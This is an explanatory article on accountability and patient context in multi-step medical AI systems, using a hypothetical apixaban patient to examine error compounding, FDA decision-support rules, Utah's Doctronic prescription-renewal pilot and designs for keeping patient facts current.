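# Accountability and patient context in medical AI systems that act over multiple steps

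## What changes when a medical AI system makes a series of decisions

Clinicians first used artificial intelligence mainly for advice. A program estimates a patient's risk of stroke, marks a suspicious area on a scan or warns that two medicines interact, and a clinician decides what to do. Since about 2024, researchers have also built medical systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Such a system may look up a patient's record, choose a test, read the result and act on it, and it may return to the same patient for months or years. It needs correct facts about the patient at every step, and someone must be accountable for each action it takes.

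### Clinical decision support and agentic systems

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician information or advice for a decision about a patient. A US government definition, the eCQI Resource Center's *Clinical decision support (CDS)*, lists alerts, reminders and guidelines as examples, all of which support the clinician's judgement.

An agentic system is an AI system that pursues a goal through several steps, choosing actions and using tools and stored information, though usage of the term varies. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a review of 557 studies, uses "AI agent" for a component and "agentic AI" for the whole arrangement of models, tools and stored information around a goal, even if it contains only one agent. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) adds that the system must evaluate what it finds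 and adapt its next action, so a fixed chain of program calls does not qualify, however long it is. It treats autonomy, meaning how much control people keep, as a separate matter, so a system can be agentic even if a clinician approves everything it does.

*Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes four components that recur in the literature: planning, action, reflection and memory. Its clinical examples are illustrations and do not come from systems in use.

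The system plans by breaking a goal into steps. When told to evaluate a patient for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle, it works out which tests to order, in what sequence, and how to interpret them. It acts by carrying out the steps through other software. For a patient with newly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, it might query the electronic health record (the provider's record of notes, diagnoses, test results and medicines), retrieve the current guideline and calculate a stroke risk score.

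Reflection is the system's check on its own work. For a 72-year-old with chest pain and a raised blood marker of heart damage, the system might find that the record has no cardiac history and flag the gap for a clinician. Memory keeps information between steps and between visits. For a patient on warfarin, an older blood thinner whose dose depends on regular clotting tests, stored results let the system detect that the values have repeatedly been below target, which may mean the patient is missing doses.

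### A patient on apixaban

A hypothetical 79-year-old woman weighs 58 kg and has atrial fibrillation. She takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily. Every 90 days, an agentic system handles the renewal, which is a new authorisation to continue a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed.

In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers of the heart quiver instead of contracting properly. Blood can pool there and clot, and a clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. Apixaban lowers this risk by blocking factor Xa, an enzyme the body needs to form clots. This also makes bleeding more likely and harder to stop, most dangerously inside the skull. If she stops taking the drug, the protection fades within a day or two. Neither refusing nor issuing a renewal is therefore a safe default for the system, since a wrong refusal exposes her to a stroke and a wrong renewal exposes her to a bleed.

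A single renewal uses all four parts. The system plans its checks, fetches her medicines and her latest kidney test, looks for gaps and contradictions, and stores the outcome for next time. If she took warfarin, she would have regular clotting tests. Apixaban doesn't require routine clotting tests, so any sign of change must come from her other results, her other medicines or what she reports.

### Why a series differs from a single decision

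Suppose that at the second renewal she mentions black stools, a possible sign of bleeding in the gut, and the system's summary of the conversation omits them. Every later renewal starts from that summary. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), a study of failures in general-purpose agents, describes how a small early mistake stays in the agent's working state and later steps reuse it as if it were correct, so the result can be internally consistent but wrong. As tasks lengthen, agents also tend to make local repairs instead of rechecking their earlier assumptions. There is no obvious reason to expect medical agents to do better. Fan and colleagues warn that an agent's memory can go out of date, conflict with the current record or carry old errors forward.

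A decision can also be right when the system makes it and wrong three months later. The recommended dose of apixaban depends on age, weight and kidney function together, and turning 80 is enough to change it for a woman who weighs 58 kg. Renewing her 5 mg prescription after that birthday would be a mistake, even if the software had worked correctly.

Current models do poorly in tests of this kind of updating. In *Seeing Is Not Acting*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models at 240 points in 40 real hospital histories where clinicians had faced a decision. They gave each model only the record available at that point. They scored answers by F1, which combines the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found. The median score across the models was 48% for picking out the relevant evidence, 18% for describing the patient's current state and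 12% for choosing the next actions. Even when a model recognised a piece of evidence, the judgement or action that should have followed was missing in 74% to 91% of cases, depending on the model.

The models' absolute scores look worse than they are. Three physicians who worked through 50 of the same decision points beat the models' average on next actions by 19 percentage points, which suggests that the physicians also fell well short of the reference answers. The test shows that the models make weak use of new facts, but it cannot show how their mistakes build on one another, because they answered each point without seeing their earlier answers.

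*ClinEnv* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the conditions of a working hospital. It turned 3,509 real admissions into staged simulations in which a model must request information from a simulated patient, nurse, laboratory and archive before committing to a decision. The best of seven models reached an F1 of 0.31. Models were far better at recovering discharge diagnoses (0.51) than at choosing treatment and other management (0.17), and they had more difficulty in the later stages. The lower figure is the relevant one here because renewing a medicine is a management decision, though an inpatient admission is a much harder setting than a routine renewal. Later stages may contain harder decisions, and the simulated patient follows the original hospital record whatever the model decides. How a system's own errors compound in one patient over time remains largely unmeasured.

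Oversight also changes. A clinician who uses decision support accepts or rejects a single output. An agentic system, as Dinc and Ardic point out, starts a sequence that can last hours or days, draws on several data sources and changes course based on intermediate results. The clinician could still inspect the end product, here the renewal. But suppose the system opened the file of another woman with a similar name who also takes apixaban 5 mg. The prescription is then correct by luck, and the next one may not be. For this reason, Baydili and colleagues want evaluators of diagnostic agents to test every transition: retrieving data, identifying the patient, choosing a test, interpreting it, and escalation, which means passing a case from the AI system to a clinician for decision.

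### How errors add up

Repetition raises the chance that something goes wrong at some point. Assume, purely for the arithmetic, that each renewal decision has a 1% chance of error and that the errors are independent, so that one error makes another neither more nor less likely. Each decision is right with probability 0.99, and 12 in a row are right with probability 0.99¹², about 0.886. The chance of at least one error is

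1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 0.114,

or about 11%. At one renewal every 90 days, she reaches the twelfth in just under three years. After 40 renewals, roughly ten years, the figure is 33%.

The assumption of independence is hard to defend. Errors could instead be concentrated in 1% of patients, whose records lack a decisive fact from the start, such as a brain haemorrhage that another hospital treated. If the system gets every renewal wrong for these patients and none wrong for anyone else, the error rate per decision is still 1%. Alternatively, the record could be complete at first, but each renewal could bring a 1% chance of losing the fact for good. The table shows all three cases for 10,000 patients with 12 renewals each.

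| How the errors arise | Patients with at least one wrong renewal | Wrong renewals in total | Wrong renewals per affected patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, 1% at each renewal | 1,136 | 1,200 | 1.1 |
| A fact is missing from the start in 1% of records | 100 | 1,200 | 12 |
| Each renewal has a 1% chance of losing a fact for good | 1,136 | 7,521 | 6.6 |

An auditor who knew only the average error rate could not tell independent errors from errors caused by a fact missing from the record, since both produce 1,200 wrong renewals. The two affect the patient very differently. After an independent error, the next renewal will probably be right, and the contradiction between the two may alert someone. An error caused by a missing fact repeats every 90 days, and the run of identical renewals looks like a stable history. A second AI system that reads the same record will probably miss the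 same fact. Baydili and colleagues similarly point out that adding agents to check one another can produce correlated reasoning and duplicated errors.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which covers general-purpose systems, likewise attributes dependent errors to the way each decision carries its state forward. There is some clinical evidence too. Bedi and colleagues (2025) assembled medical pipelines from components that each performed well alone. According to the summary in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026), errors earlier in the pipeline caused components that rarely invented facts in isolation to do so at rates approaching 14%. Testing each component separately would not have predicted this increase.

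### What has to survive from step to step

Four things must still be intact at the twelfth renewal. The broadest is patient context, meaning the facts about a patient that a decision depends on, including medical history, medicines, test results, allergies and stated wishes.

A contraindication is a fact about the patient that makes a treatment unsafe. An absolute contraindication always rules the treatment out, while a relative one rules it out unless the benefit outweighs the risk. Active serious bleeding is an absolute contraindication to apixaban, and an old stomach ulcer is a relative one. Contraindications need separate care because a system can keep the fact without showing that it matters for the drug, for instance when a summary lists "ulcer, 2019" among a dozen past complaints.

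The system also has to retain the patient's risk tolerance from one decision to the next, meaning how much chance of one harm she accepts to avoid another. She may fear a disabling stroke far more than a bleed, or the reverse. A laboratory can repeat a kidney test if the system loses the result, but the only way to recover a lost preference is to ask her again.

Finally, a person must be accountable. The doctor who first prescribed the apixaban may have left the practice by the fifth renewal. Dinc and Ardic place responsibility with licensed clinicians, who have the authority to accept, modify or reject an agent's recommendations. Legal liability aside, this works only if a clinician sees the decision.

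### How much autonomy the systems have in practice

In the systems that Aránguiz Dias and colleagues heard about, a clinician nearly always does. The team, most of them at Stanford University, interviewed 20 people based in the United States between August and December 2025. All had worked with healthcare AI, as developers, as specialists who fit such systems into clinical work, or as clinicians and other end users. The researchers chose some participants to cover these groups and found others through referrals. Each interview lasted 45 to 60 minutes. The team analyzed the interviews using grounded theory, which builds categories from the transcripts instead of testing a hypothesis fixed in advance.

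Nearly every participant said that current systems need continuing human oversight, above all in diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions. One clinical AI researcher called them "0% autonomous". Participants attributed this need to liability and technical limits, and to the fact that society has no arrangement for dealing with machines that are sometimes wrong. Agentic products were used mainly in documentation, billing and scheduling, where a mistake does less harm. One participant described an assistant for programming brain stimulators that cut the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, though the clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect.

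Aránguiz Dias and colleagues argue that the language of autonomy is misleading, because vendors describe products as autonomous or agentic when hospitals run them as closely supervised assistants. Developers in the sample took "agentic" to mean planning, memory and tool use, while clinicians tended to take it to mean automating a workflow with set steps, so the same product could be agentic to one group and not to the other. When something goes wrong, this confusion lets the developer call the product a mere tool and the hospital point to the vendor's promises, while the clinician is blamed either way. The researchers want regulators to make vendors disclose both the level of autonomy a system is designed for and the level they advertise.

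The interviews are better evidence of how people in the field talk than of what the systems do. The sample leaned towards technical people at universities and companies, with few front-line clinicians, patients or regulators, and nobody observed a system at work. Two of the conclusions are also too strong. The claim that deployed systems show "decreasing" autonomy requires measurements over time, and the study had only a single round of interviews. The claim that no fully autonomous system exists in clinical settings is hard to reconcile with the autonomous detector of diabetic eye disease that Fan and colleagues cite from 2018, which was evaluated in primary care. That detector performs one fixed task and is not agentic, but it shows that autonomy in medicine is possible within narrow limits. The same question arises for prescription renewals in Utah's pilots of 2025 and 2026.

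Fan and colleagues more usefully describe autonomy as a property of a particular task, setting and set of permissions, rather than of a model. There is then no general answer to whether a system that renews a patient's apixaban is autonomous. It might retrieve the patient's kidney results without approval, need a clinician's approval to issue the renewal, and have no permission to change the dose.

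## Deciding what the system may do without a clinician

Before anyone can grant permissions of this kind, they have to list every action the system can take. For the apixaban renewals, the system reads the patient's record, asks her questions, stores a summary, decides whether to renew and sends a prescription to the pharmacy. Depending on how engineers have connected it to other software, it may also be able to order a blood test, change the dose or stop the drug. If the list leaves out any of these actions, the system may end up with a permission that nobody meant to give it.

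### Sorting actions by harm and reversibility

A system recommends an action when it proposes the action and someone else decides. It authorises an action when the action can go ahead on the system's decision alone, and it executes an action by carrying it out, for instance by transmitting a prescription. The same software can do these in different combinations. At first, a doctor might authorise each prescription renewal that the system recommends, and the system then transmits it. If the doctor later stops approving renewals in advance, the system starts to authorise them, even though its code has not changed.

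Each action then needs to be rated on how much harm an error could do and whether someone could undo it before the harm occurs. Undoing an error requires someone to notice it, as well as a technical means of reversing it. A pharmacy can cancel a prescription that the patient hasn't collected, but only if someone spots the mistake in time. The table shows one way to sort the actions for the woman on apixaban.

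| Action | Serious result of an error | Chance to undo it | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read her record | Another patient's facts enter the decision | Good, if a later step checks her identity again | Acts alone |
| Store a summary for next time | A lost warning sign affects every later renewal | Good only if the original conversation survives | Acts alone, but keeps the original |
| Pass the case to a clinician | She runs out of tablets while waiting | Good, if someone watches the queue | Acts alone |
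| Renew at the same dose | Major bleeding | Good until she starts the new tablets | Clinician approves first |
| Refuse to renew | Stroke | Poor once her tablets run out | Clinician decides |
| Change the dose, stop the drug or start another | Stroke, major bleeding or a new side effect | Poor once she follows the instruction | No permission |

Refusal needs its own permission because it is not a safe default for this patient. A designer might leave it off such a list because a system that declines to act appears to have done nothing. Storing a summary can cause the repeated errors described earlier, even though it seems routine. What the system may do alone also depends on the drug. A wrong renewal of vitamin E would rarely matter, so a system could reasonably renew it without a clinician long before anyone let it renew apixaban that way.

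The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is considering a similar scheme in a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, issued on 18 August (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the scheme's two axes. One runs from giving information to acting with full autonomy, and the other from limited to severe consequences if someone relies on a wrong output. A stroke risk score that a cardiologist reads would sit low on the first axis, while an apixaban renewal that no clinician sees would sit high on both. Reversibility has no axis of its own, so an assessor would have to count it as part of the consequences.

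The discussion paper also covers how to weigh a system that escalates too little against one that escalates too much, and whether outputs aimed at patients carry more risk than outputs aimed at professionals. It is not guidance and does not commit the FDA to anything. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two axes but asks the FDA to refine them. The agency had received hundreds of comments by early November, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026).

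### When decision support becomes a medical device

The rules already in force draw a line between supporting a clinician's decision and replacing it. The 21st Century Cures Act, a federal law of 2016, took some decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the agency's current guidance on that exclusion. It dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced a version issued on 6 January, with only a minor correction. To fall outside device regulation, software must meet all four of these criteria:

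1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as an electrocardiogram trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a recorded test result or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional or gives that person recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

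A system that renews apixaban can meet the first two criteria. A kidney result in the patient's record counts as medical information, whereas software that calculates the result from the laboratory instrument's raw signal would be a device. The third criterion is harder to meet, because the FDA interprets it as covering software that informs a professional's judgement and does not replace or direct it.

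The fourth criterion addresses automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when their own judgement or the evidence should have made them reject it. The agency distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because no prompt appeared. It recommends that developers explain in plain language what data the software uses, how they built and validated it, and how its logic applies to each patient. The output should also flag missing or unexpected data.

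A doctor who sees only the words "renewal appropriate" beside a patient's name can either agree or start the whole assessment again. If the screen also shows that the patient is 79, that her recorded weight is 14 months old and that her last kidney test was in March, the doctor can question the basis for the renewal. But the criterion concerns only what the software is intended to enable, and a doctor who could review the basis of a recommendation may still approve it without looking. The FDA treats urgent decisions differently because a clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review.

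A system that issues the renewal itself fails the third and fourth criteria on a plain reading, because no professional receives a recommendation or reviews its basis. The guidance also treats software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device. If a doctor approves every renewal first, the case for not treating the software as a device is stronger but not secure. A single instruction to renew could count as a specific treatment output, which fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Removing the doctor's prior approval could therefore change the software's legal position even if the software stayed the same.

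If the system were a device, it would be subject to federal device requirements, which can include clearance or approval before marketing, but it would not be illegal. The FDA can decide not to enforce these requirements, and the guidance is not legally binding.

### The FDA's position on Utah

Utah tested the limits of what AI may do without a clinician when it allowed a company called Doctronic to renew prescriptions through a chatbot. In the United States, the states regulate the practice of medicine and the FDA regulates devices. Doctronic's executives consider their system part of medical practice, which would put it under state authority. Kirk Cullimore, the state senator who sponsored the law behind the pilot, took a similar position in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*. He cited a principle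 of "doctor, not device" and said that automation should support human judgement without replacing it. That is close to the test the FDA uses to decide which software falls outside device regulation, and a system that renews prescriptions without a doctor's approval would fail it.

The FDA has not publicly settled the matter. Early in 2026 it declined to comment on the pilot, according to Mondaq's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. By July a spokesperson had confirmed that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbot and said it was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes this as a hands-off approach. Doctronic's executives would not tell the reporter whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

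Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, quotes a firmer view from a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, that the chatbot "should probably be considered a device". The article also predicts that nothing will happen unless the FDA acts. The guidance supports treating the chatbot as a device, at least for renewals without prior review. The FDA's inaction leaves Doctronic free to operate for now, but it is not evidence that the agency has examined the system and found it safe.

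Utah cannot resolve the federal question by contract. Its agreement with Doctronic leaves federal law in force and makes the company responsible for any federal permits it needs.

### What the Doctronic agreement permits

That contract is a regulatory mitigation agreement, which temporarily suspends enforcement of named state rules for one AI product under certain conditions. The published text, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, is titled a draft but has signatures dated 23 and 24 October 2025. The pilot became public in January 2026.

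The agreement ran for 12 months from the last signature, so its first term ended in late October 2026. Doctronic could request one extension of up to 12 months if it applied at least 30 days before the term ended. It is unclear whether the state granted one.

The system may renew a medicine only if it is on a closed list and a licensed provider has already prescribed it. Each renewal must be for 30, 60 or 90 days. The system may not start a new drug, alter a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance (a drug legally restricted because people may misuse it). A patient can have only a limited number of renewals before seeing a clinician in person or by telehealth. The limit depends on the drug, but the agreement does not specify the numbers.

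The procedure also requires the patient to prove her identity and photograph her pill bottle or an old label. The system then checks a national record of prescriptions for a newer one. If the newer prescription has a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a provider licensed in Utah. If the woman's cardiologist had halved her apixaban last month and she photographed an old bottle by mistake, this check should catch the error.

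The result is worse if the system can't identify her, match her name to the label or read the prescription details. It then tells her that it can't help and gives her an email address for technical support. The agreement does not require a transfer to a clinician at this point, although she has a general right to ask for a physician's review. Someone with a smudged label and two apixaban tablets left has an urgent medical problem, and an email to technical support may not solve it before the tablets run out. In the sorting above, this would be a refusal made without a clinician.

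The list of medicines has 192 entries, from vitamin E and melatonin to non-insulin diabetes drugs and blood thinners. It includes the blood thinners apixaban (entry 9) and rivaroxaban, which belong to the same class, but not warfarin. The agreement gives no reason for leaving warfarin out. Patients on warfarin need regular clotting tests, which make renewals more work but also provide a warning that apixaban patients don't get.

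Michelle Mello, a Stanford law professor, considers most of the listed medicines low risk, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. That seems fair, but the list has no separate tier for the riskier ones. It gives each drug's name, class and usual conditions, but no dose, age limit or maximum duration, and it often omits the form. For example, it lists ketorolac, a painkiller, without specifying tablets or eye drops. The US label limits the tablets to five days, while the shortest renewal under the agreement is 30 days.

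A list that approves drugs one at a time also cannot exclude dangerous combinations. Ibuprofen and naproxen are both on the list, and either would raise this patient's risk of bleeding if she took it with apixaban. The system relies on its interaction check to detect these combinations.

The list has become slightly shorter since the signing. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that several drugs were removed, including one for irregular heartbeats, but slides that the State of Utah prepared for its medical board record only one removal. The heart drug was probably flecainide, the only drug that the list explicitly links to arrhythmia.

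### Which state rules Utah suspended

Doctronic needed the agreement because Utah law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. For renewals covered by the agreement, the state's Division of Professional Licensing promised not to enforce the rules against unlicensed practice. It also relaxed parts of the telehealth law. If the system follows the agreed procedure, it counts as complying with the duties to take a clinical history and with a restriction concerning patient-supplied histories. The system does not have to create and keep a medical record that the patient can obtain. A separate clause protects clinicians whose only role is to be named as the prescriber on the prescription.

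The suspension is narrow. Patients can still sue, and the laws on privacy, cybersecurity and disclosure still apply. Doctronic's other services get no protection, and the company loses its protection for renewals if it breaks the terms. Either the AI office or Doctronic can end the agreement at any time without giving a reason.

These limits can change, though. Doctronic's operating plan contains the renewal periods, the ban on altering treatment and the escalation rules, and the director of the AI office may amend it in writing after consulting the licensing division. Mello warns of scope creep, in which people approve one use of AI and soon find that they have allowed much more. A hospital setting its own limits could guard against this by requiring new evidence and a second signature for every expansion, while letting one person narrow the scope immediately.

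### Narrower limits in other pilots

Utah's agreement with another company, Legion Health, covers only maintenance medicines for psychiatric conditions, such as common antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce contrasts this with Doctronic's broad list for primary care. The Legion agreement excludes controlled substances and antipsychotics, and the system cannot issue new prescriptions or change doses. It must hand the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, severe side effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person.

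These stops are easier to test than the equivalent terms for Doctronic, whose system must escalate when clinical complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds" that the agreement does not state. An evaluator can give Legion's system 100 simulated patients who mention suicidal thoughts and count how many reach a clinician, but would need to find out Doctronic's thresholds before running a comparable test on its system. Legion's approach is possible partly because its pilot covers a small group of related drugs. A list of nearly 200 medicines would need many sets of stops, including one for blood thinners that covered black stools, a recent head injury and a fall in kidney function.

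Utah's programme has continued to grow, with pilots by Nolla and August AI alongside those of Doctronic and Legion, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*). Limits written for renewals would not be enough for a system that issued first prescriptions, because the system itself would have to judge whether the drug suited the patient. With a renewal, a clinician has already made that judgement.

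### The dispute over routine renewals

Doctronic's proposal to the state describes many renewals as routine work that clinicians often approve without any patient contact or after a standard set of questions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) rejected that view in a letter of 20 April 2026, which 11 of its 14 members signed. According to the Board, every refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making to adjust the dose, watch for side effects, contraindications and new interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. Without this, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately.

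It also objected to the process because it had learned of the pilot only after the system went live. The letter dates the agreement to 6 January 2026, but the parties had signed it more than ten weeks earlier, which strengthens the complaint.

The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the licensing division and the AI office pointed out that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They added that the system must assess the patient each time by verifying the medicine, screening for side effects and interactions, confirming allergies and judging whether the treatment still works. They also wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that it incorporated many of their suggestions. The directors invited the Board to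 review the pilot's data and future proposals, but reminded its members that their role was advisory.

The state and the Board both accept that every renewal needs an assessment, but they disagree over whether software can carry it out. The state's main reason for continuing the pilot is that a physician approves every renewal. This addresses the Board's objection only for the first stage, because the agreement provides for later stages in which a physician reviews prescriptions after they are issued or reviews only a sample.

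The reply also describes the medicines as treatments for "specific chronic conditions", but the list includes drugs for coughs, colds and diarrhoea. The study that Doctronic submitted as evidence compared the system's diagnoses with those of clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations and did not test renewals. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on refills before the launch.

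The Board's case also has a gap, because the Board compares the software with a careful reassessment, which many patients don't get if Doctronic is right about ordinary practice. Doctronic has a commercial interest in making that claim, but a fair test would still compare the system with the renewals that clinicians actually issue, including the hurried ones, and neither letter includes that comparison.

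For the woman on apixaban, the answer depends largely on which renewal it is. At 79, with stable kidney function, no bleeding and no new medicines, she needs the same prescription as before. Competent questions and a recent blood test could establish that. In this case, the Board's position is hard to defend unless it can show that a clinician would notice something the system would miss.

By the first renewal after her 80th birthday, her recommended dose has fallen to 2.5 mg twice daily. She could still pass every check described in the state's reply, because she has no new symptom, allergy or medicine to report and the pharmacy record contains no newer prescription. The agreement requires the system to confirm her current dose and ask whether she has had the appropriate laboratory tests. None of its listed steps expressly requires the system to check whether the dose still suits her age,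 weight and kidney function, although the general instruction to follow clinical guidelines might cover this.

The ban on changing doses doesn't prevent this mistake, because it stops the system from prescribing 2.5 mg but allows it to renew 5 mg, which is now the wrong dose. The system's only correct action is to pass the case to a clinician before her tablets run out. The Board is therefore right that a renewal can involve a decision about the dose. But a simple rule based on age, weight and a kidney result would detect the need for that decision in this case more reliably than a tired doctor. A clinician is still needed to assess her and write the new prescription.

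Even that rule could apply too late. If the system renews her 5 mg tablets for 90 days a month before her birthday, the dose is correct at first but too high for the last 60 days of the supply. A 30-day renewal would avoid this. The agreement allows renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days but does not require the system to choose between them based on what is about to change for the patient.

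## Keeping the patient's record complete and current between decisions

The system can choose the shorter supply for that reason only if it knows her date of birth, current weight and latest kidney result when it decides. Her weight can change over a year, and a course of painkillers can raise her risk of bleeding within days. A record that was complete at one renewal can therefore be inadequate by the next, even if the software has lost no data.

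### How facts about a patient go missing

Some facts never reach the system. Under the agreement between the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Doctronic, the system works from a photograph of the label or bottle, the patient's answers and dispensing records from Surescripts, which list the prescriptions a patient has filled. Those records contain no results for creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood. A high creatinine level suggests that the kidneys are working poorly. The system must ask about appropriate laboratory tests, but the agreement does not require it to obtain the results. If the woman on apixaban says that she had her test, her answer does not show whether her creatinine has doubled.

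Such a gap is hard to spot because an empty field can mean that a doctor ruled out kidney disease or that nobody checked for it. A search under the wrong test code may also return nothing, just as it would for a patient who had never had the test. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that agents have to write database code to query health records, and that errors in it can lead to unsafe conclusions. Patients also omit history, both deliberately and by accident, as the Utah Medical Board's chair, Alan Smith, told state officials in May, according to the board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). He also said that an AI system's interpretation is only as good as the information it receives.

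Other facts arrive out of date. A weight recorded as exactly 58 kg at five renewals in a row is more likely to be one old measurement copied forward than a perfectly stable weight.

Summaries also lose facts. A language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so a system may have the model summarize a long history and read the summary next time. Suppose the patient says in June that she has had nosebleeds twice a week since she started a new tablet, and the summary reads "occasional nosebleeds". The summary omits the frequency and the link to the new tablet, which a clinician would act on, though it isn't exactly false. Someone would notice the omission only by comparing the summary with the original conversation.

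A later statement can also overwrite an earlier one. Suppose a hospital recorded a patient's stomach bleed in 2021. In September the system asks her about bleeding problems, and she says no because she thinks the question is about the past few weeks. If the newest answer always replaces older ones, her history no longer includes the bleed. The rule has to depend on the type of fact. A new weight, or a new dose set by her cardiologist, should replace the old one as the current value, but a past event should stay in the record unless a clinician establishes that the entry was a mistake.

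Finally, one component may fail to pass a fact to the next. Doctronic's proposal describes a "multi-agent" system, in which several AI components share the work. In such a system, one component might interview the patient and another decide on the renewal. The patient might mention that a dentist will remove two of her teeth next week, but the interviewing component might pass on only the drug, the dose and "no side effects". An audit of the interview would find the dental work in the transcript, and an audit of the decision would find it reasonable given its input, so an auditor would have to compare the transcript with that input to find the omission.

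An evaluator can tell these failures apart by planting a fact in a test patient's record and following it through every step to the final decision. The step where the fact disappears is the one that needs repair, because better summaries, for example, will not recover a kidney result that the system never requested.

### Storing facts so that they last

A more durable design keeps a structured patient state, a set of entries that ordinary software stores and the language model cannot freely rewrite. Each entry has a value, a source, a date and an expiry date, after which the system must check the entry again. Xu and colleagues give an example of a similar timeline built from clinical notes, in which primary care noted forgetfulness ten years ago, neurology noted getting lost five years ago and psychiatry noted apathy two years ago. The neurology entry also records that the patient's wife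 reported the symptom, which helps a later reader judge how much to trust it.

The table shows part of the state for the woman on apixaban, whose next renewal is due on 15 September 2026. The values are invented, and a clinician would have to set the intervals for checking.

| Fact | Value | Source | Date | Check again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 79, born 14 November 1946 | Identity check | 17 June 2026 | 14 November 2026, when she turns 80 |
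| Weight | 58 kg | Clinic scales | 15 July 2025 | 15 July 2026 (overdue) |
| Creatinine | 1.1 mg/dL (97 µmol/L) | Hospital laboratory | 10 March 2026 | 10 September 2026 (overdue) |
| Apixaban | 5 mg twice daily | Dispensing record and photograph of bottle | 17 June 2026 | Every renewal |
| Amlodipine, for blood pressure | 5 mg once daily | Dispensing record | 2 August 2026 | Every renewal |
| Painkillers bought without a prescription | None | Patient's answer | 17 June 2026 | Every renewal |

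Two entries, her weight and her creatinine, are overdue. She can weigh herself that morning, and the system can store the new figure as her own report. Because she can't measure her own creatinine, the system has to find a newer result or pass the case to a clinician before her tablets run out, so it should run the check a few weeks before the renewal is due. The system should also compare each date in the last column with the end of the new supply. A 90-day supply issued on 15 September lasts until 14 December, a month after her 80th birthday, so her age needs attention now even though the entry is still correct.

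"None" in the last row means she answered the question. If nobody had asked her, the entry should read "unknown", and the system should treat that as a reason to ask.

The source column also distinguishes the system's own renewals from a doctor's prescriptions. Doctronic sends its refill data to Surescripts, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), and the system queries Surescripts for the latest prescription before each renewal. By the second renewal, the newest entry may be the one the system itself produced 90 days earlier. Unless the entry's source is clear, it could be mistaken for independent evidence that a doctor still wants her on 5 mg.

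Facts that affect safety, such as a past bleed or an allergy, belong in these entries as well as in the model's free-text summary. The model can propose a change, but the software should accept it only under fixed rules. When the hospital's entry conflicts with the patient's answer, the software should keep both and mark the conflict. Doctronic's system must escalate when it detects conflicting information, and it can detect a conflict only if it still has both statements.

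The system should reload the state before every action. Suppose a physician takes two days to approve the renewal and a hospital admits her with a bleed in the meantime. A system working from the facts it loaded at the start would still send the prescription. Reloading just before transmission would prevent this, provided news of the admission reaches the system.

A structured state preserves errors as well as facts. If one patient's creatinine result gets into another patient's file, it reappears at every renewal with a date and source that make it look trustworthy. Clinicians therefore need a way to correct an entry while keeping the old value visible. Errors can also arise when an agent extracts facts from notes. Xu and colleagues report that agents struggle to convert notes into standard data formats, and that clinicians' shorthand and unstated assumptions make the notes hard to interpret.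 Each extracted entry should link to the sentence it came from so that a clinician can check it quickly.

### What researchers have tested

There is little direct evidence on whether medical agents keep a patient's facts intact over months. Fan and colleagues searched for studies published up to July 2026 and found that most of the evidence came from public benchmarks, simulations, old patient data and small expert panels. Researchers measured task performance more consistently than the reliability of the process or whether each conclusion could be traced to its evidence. A test that scores only the final answer cannot distinguish a system that used this month's creatinine from one that reached the same answer with last year's.

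Xu and colleagues, who reviewed 223 studies, describe coherence over long conversations as an open problem and add that agents trained on fixed datasets may not cope with unpredictable real ones. Records that span years are also difficult to read because the early signs of a disease are sparse and scattered across many notes. Both reviews accept memory across the steps of a task as one sign of an agentic system, but those steps can all fall within a single session. A large number of studies on agents with memory therefore does not show that systems can return to the same patient after 90 days and still have the right facts.

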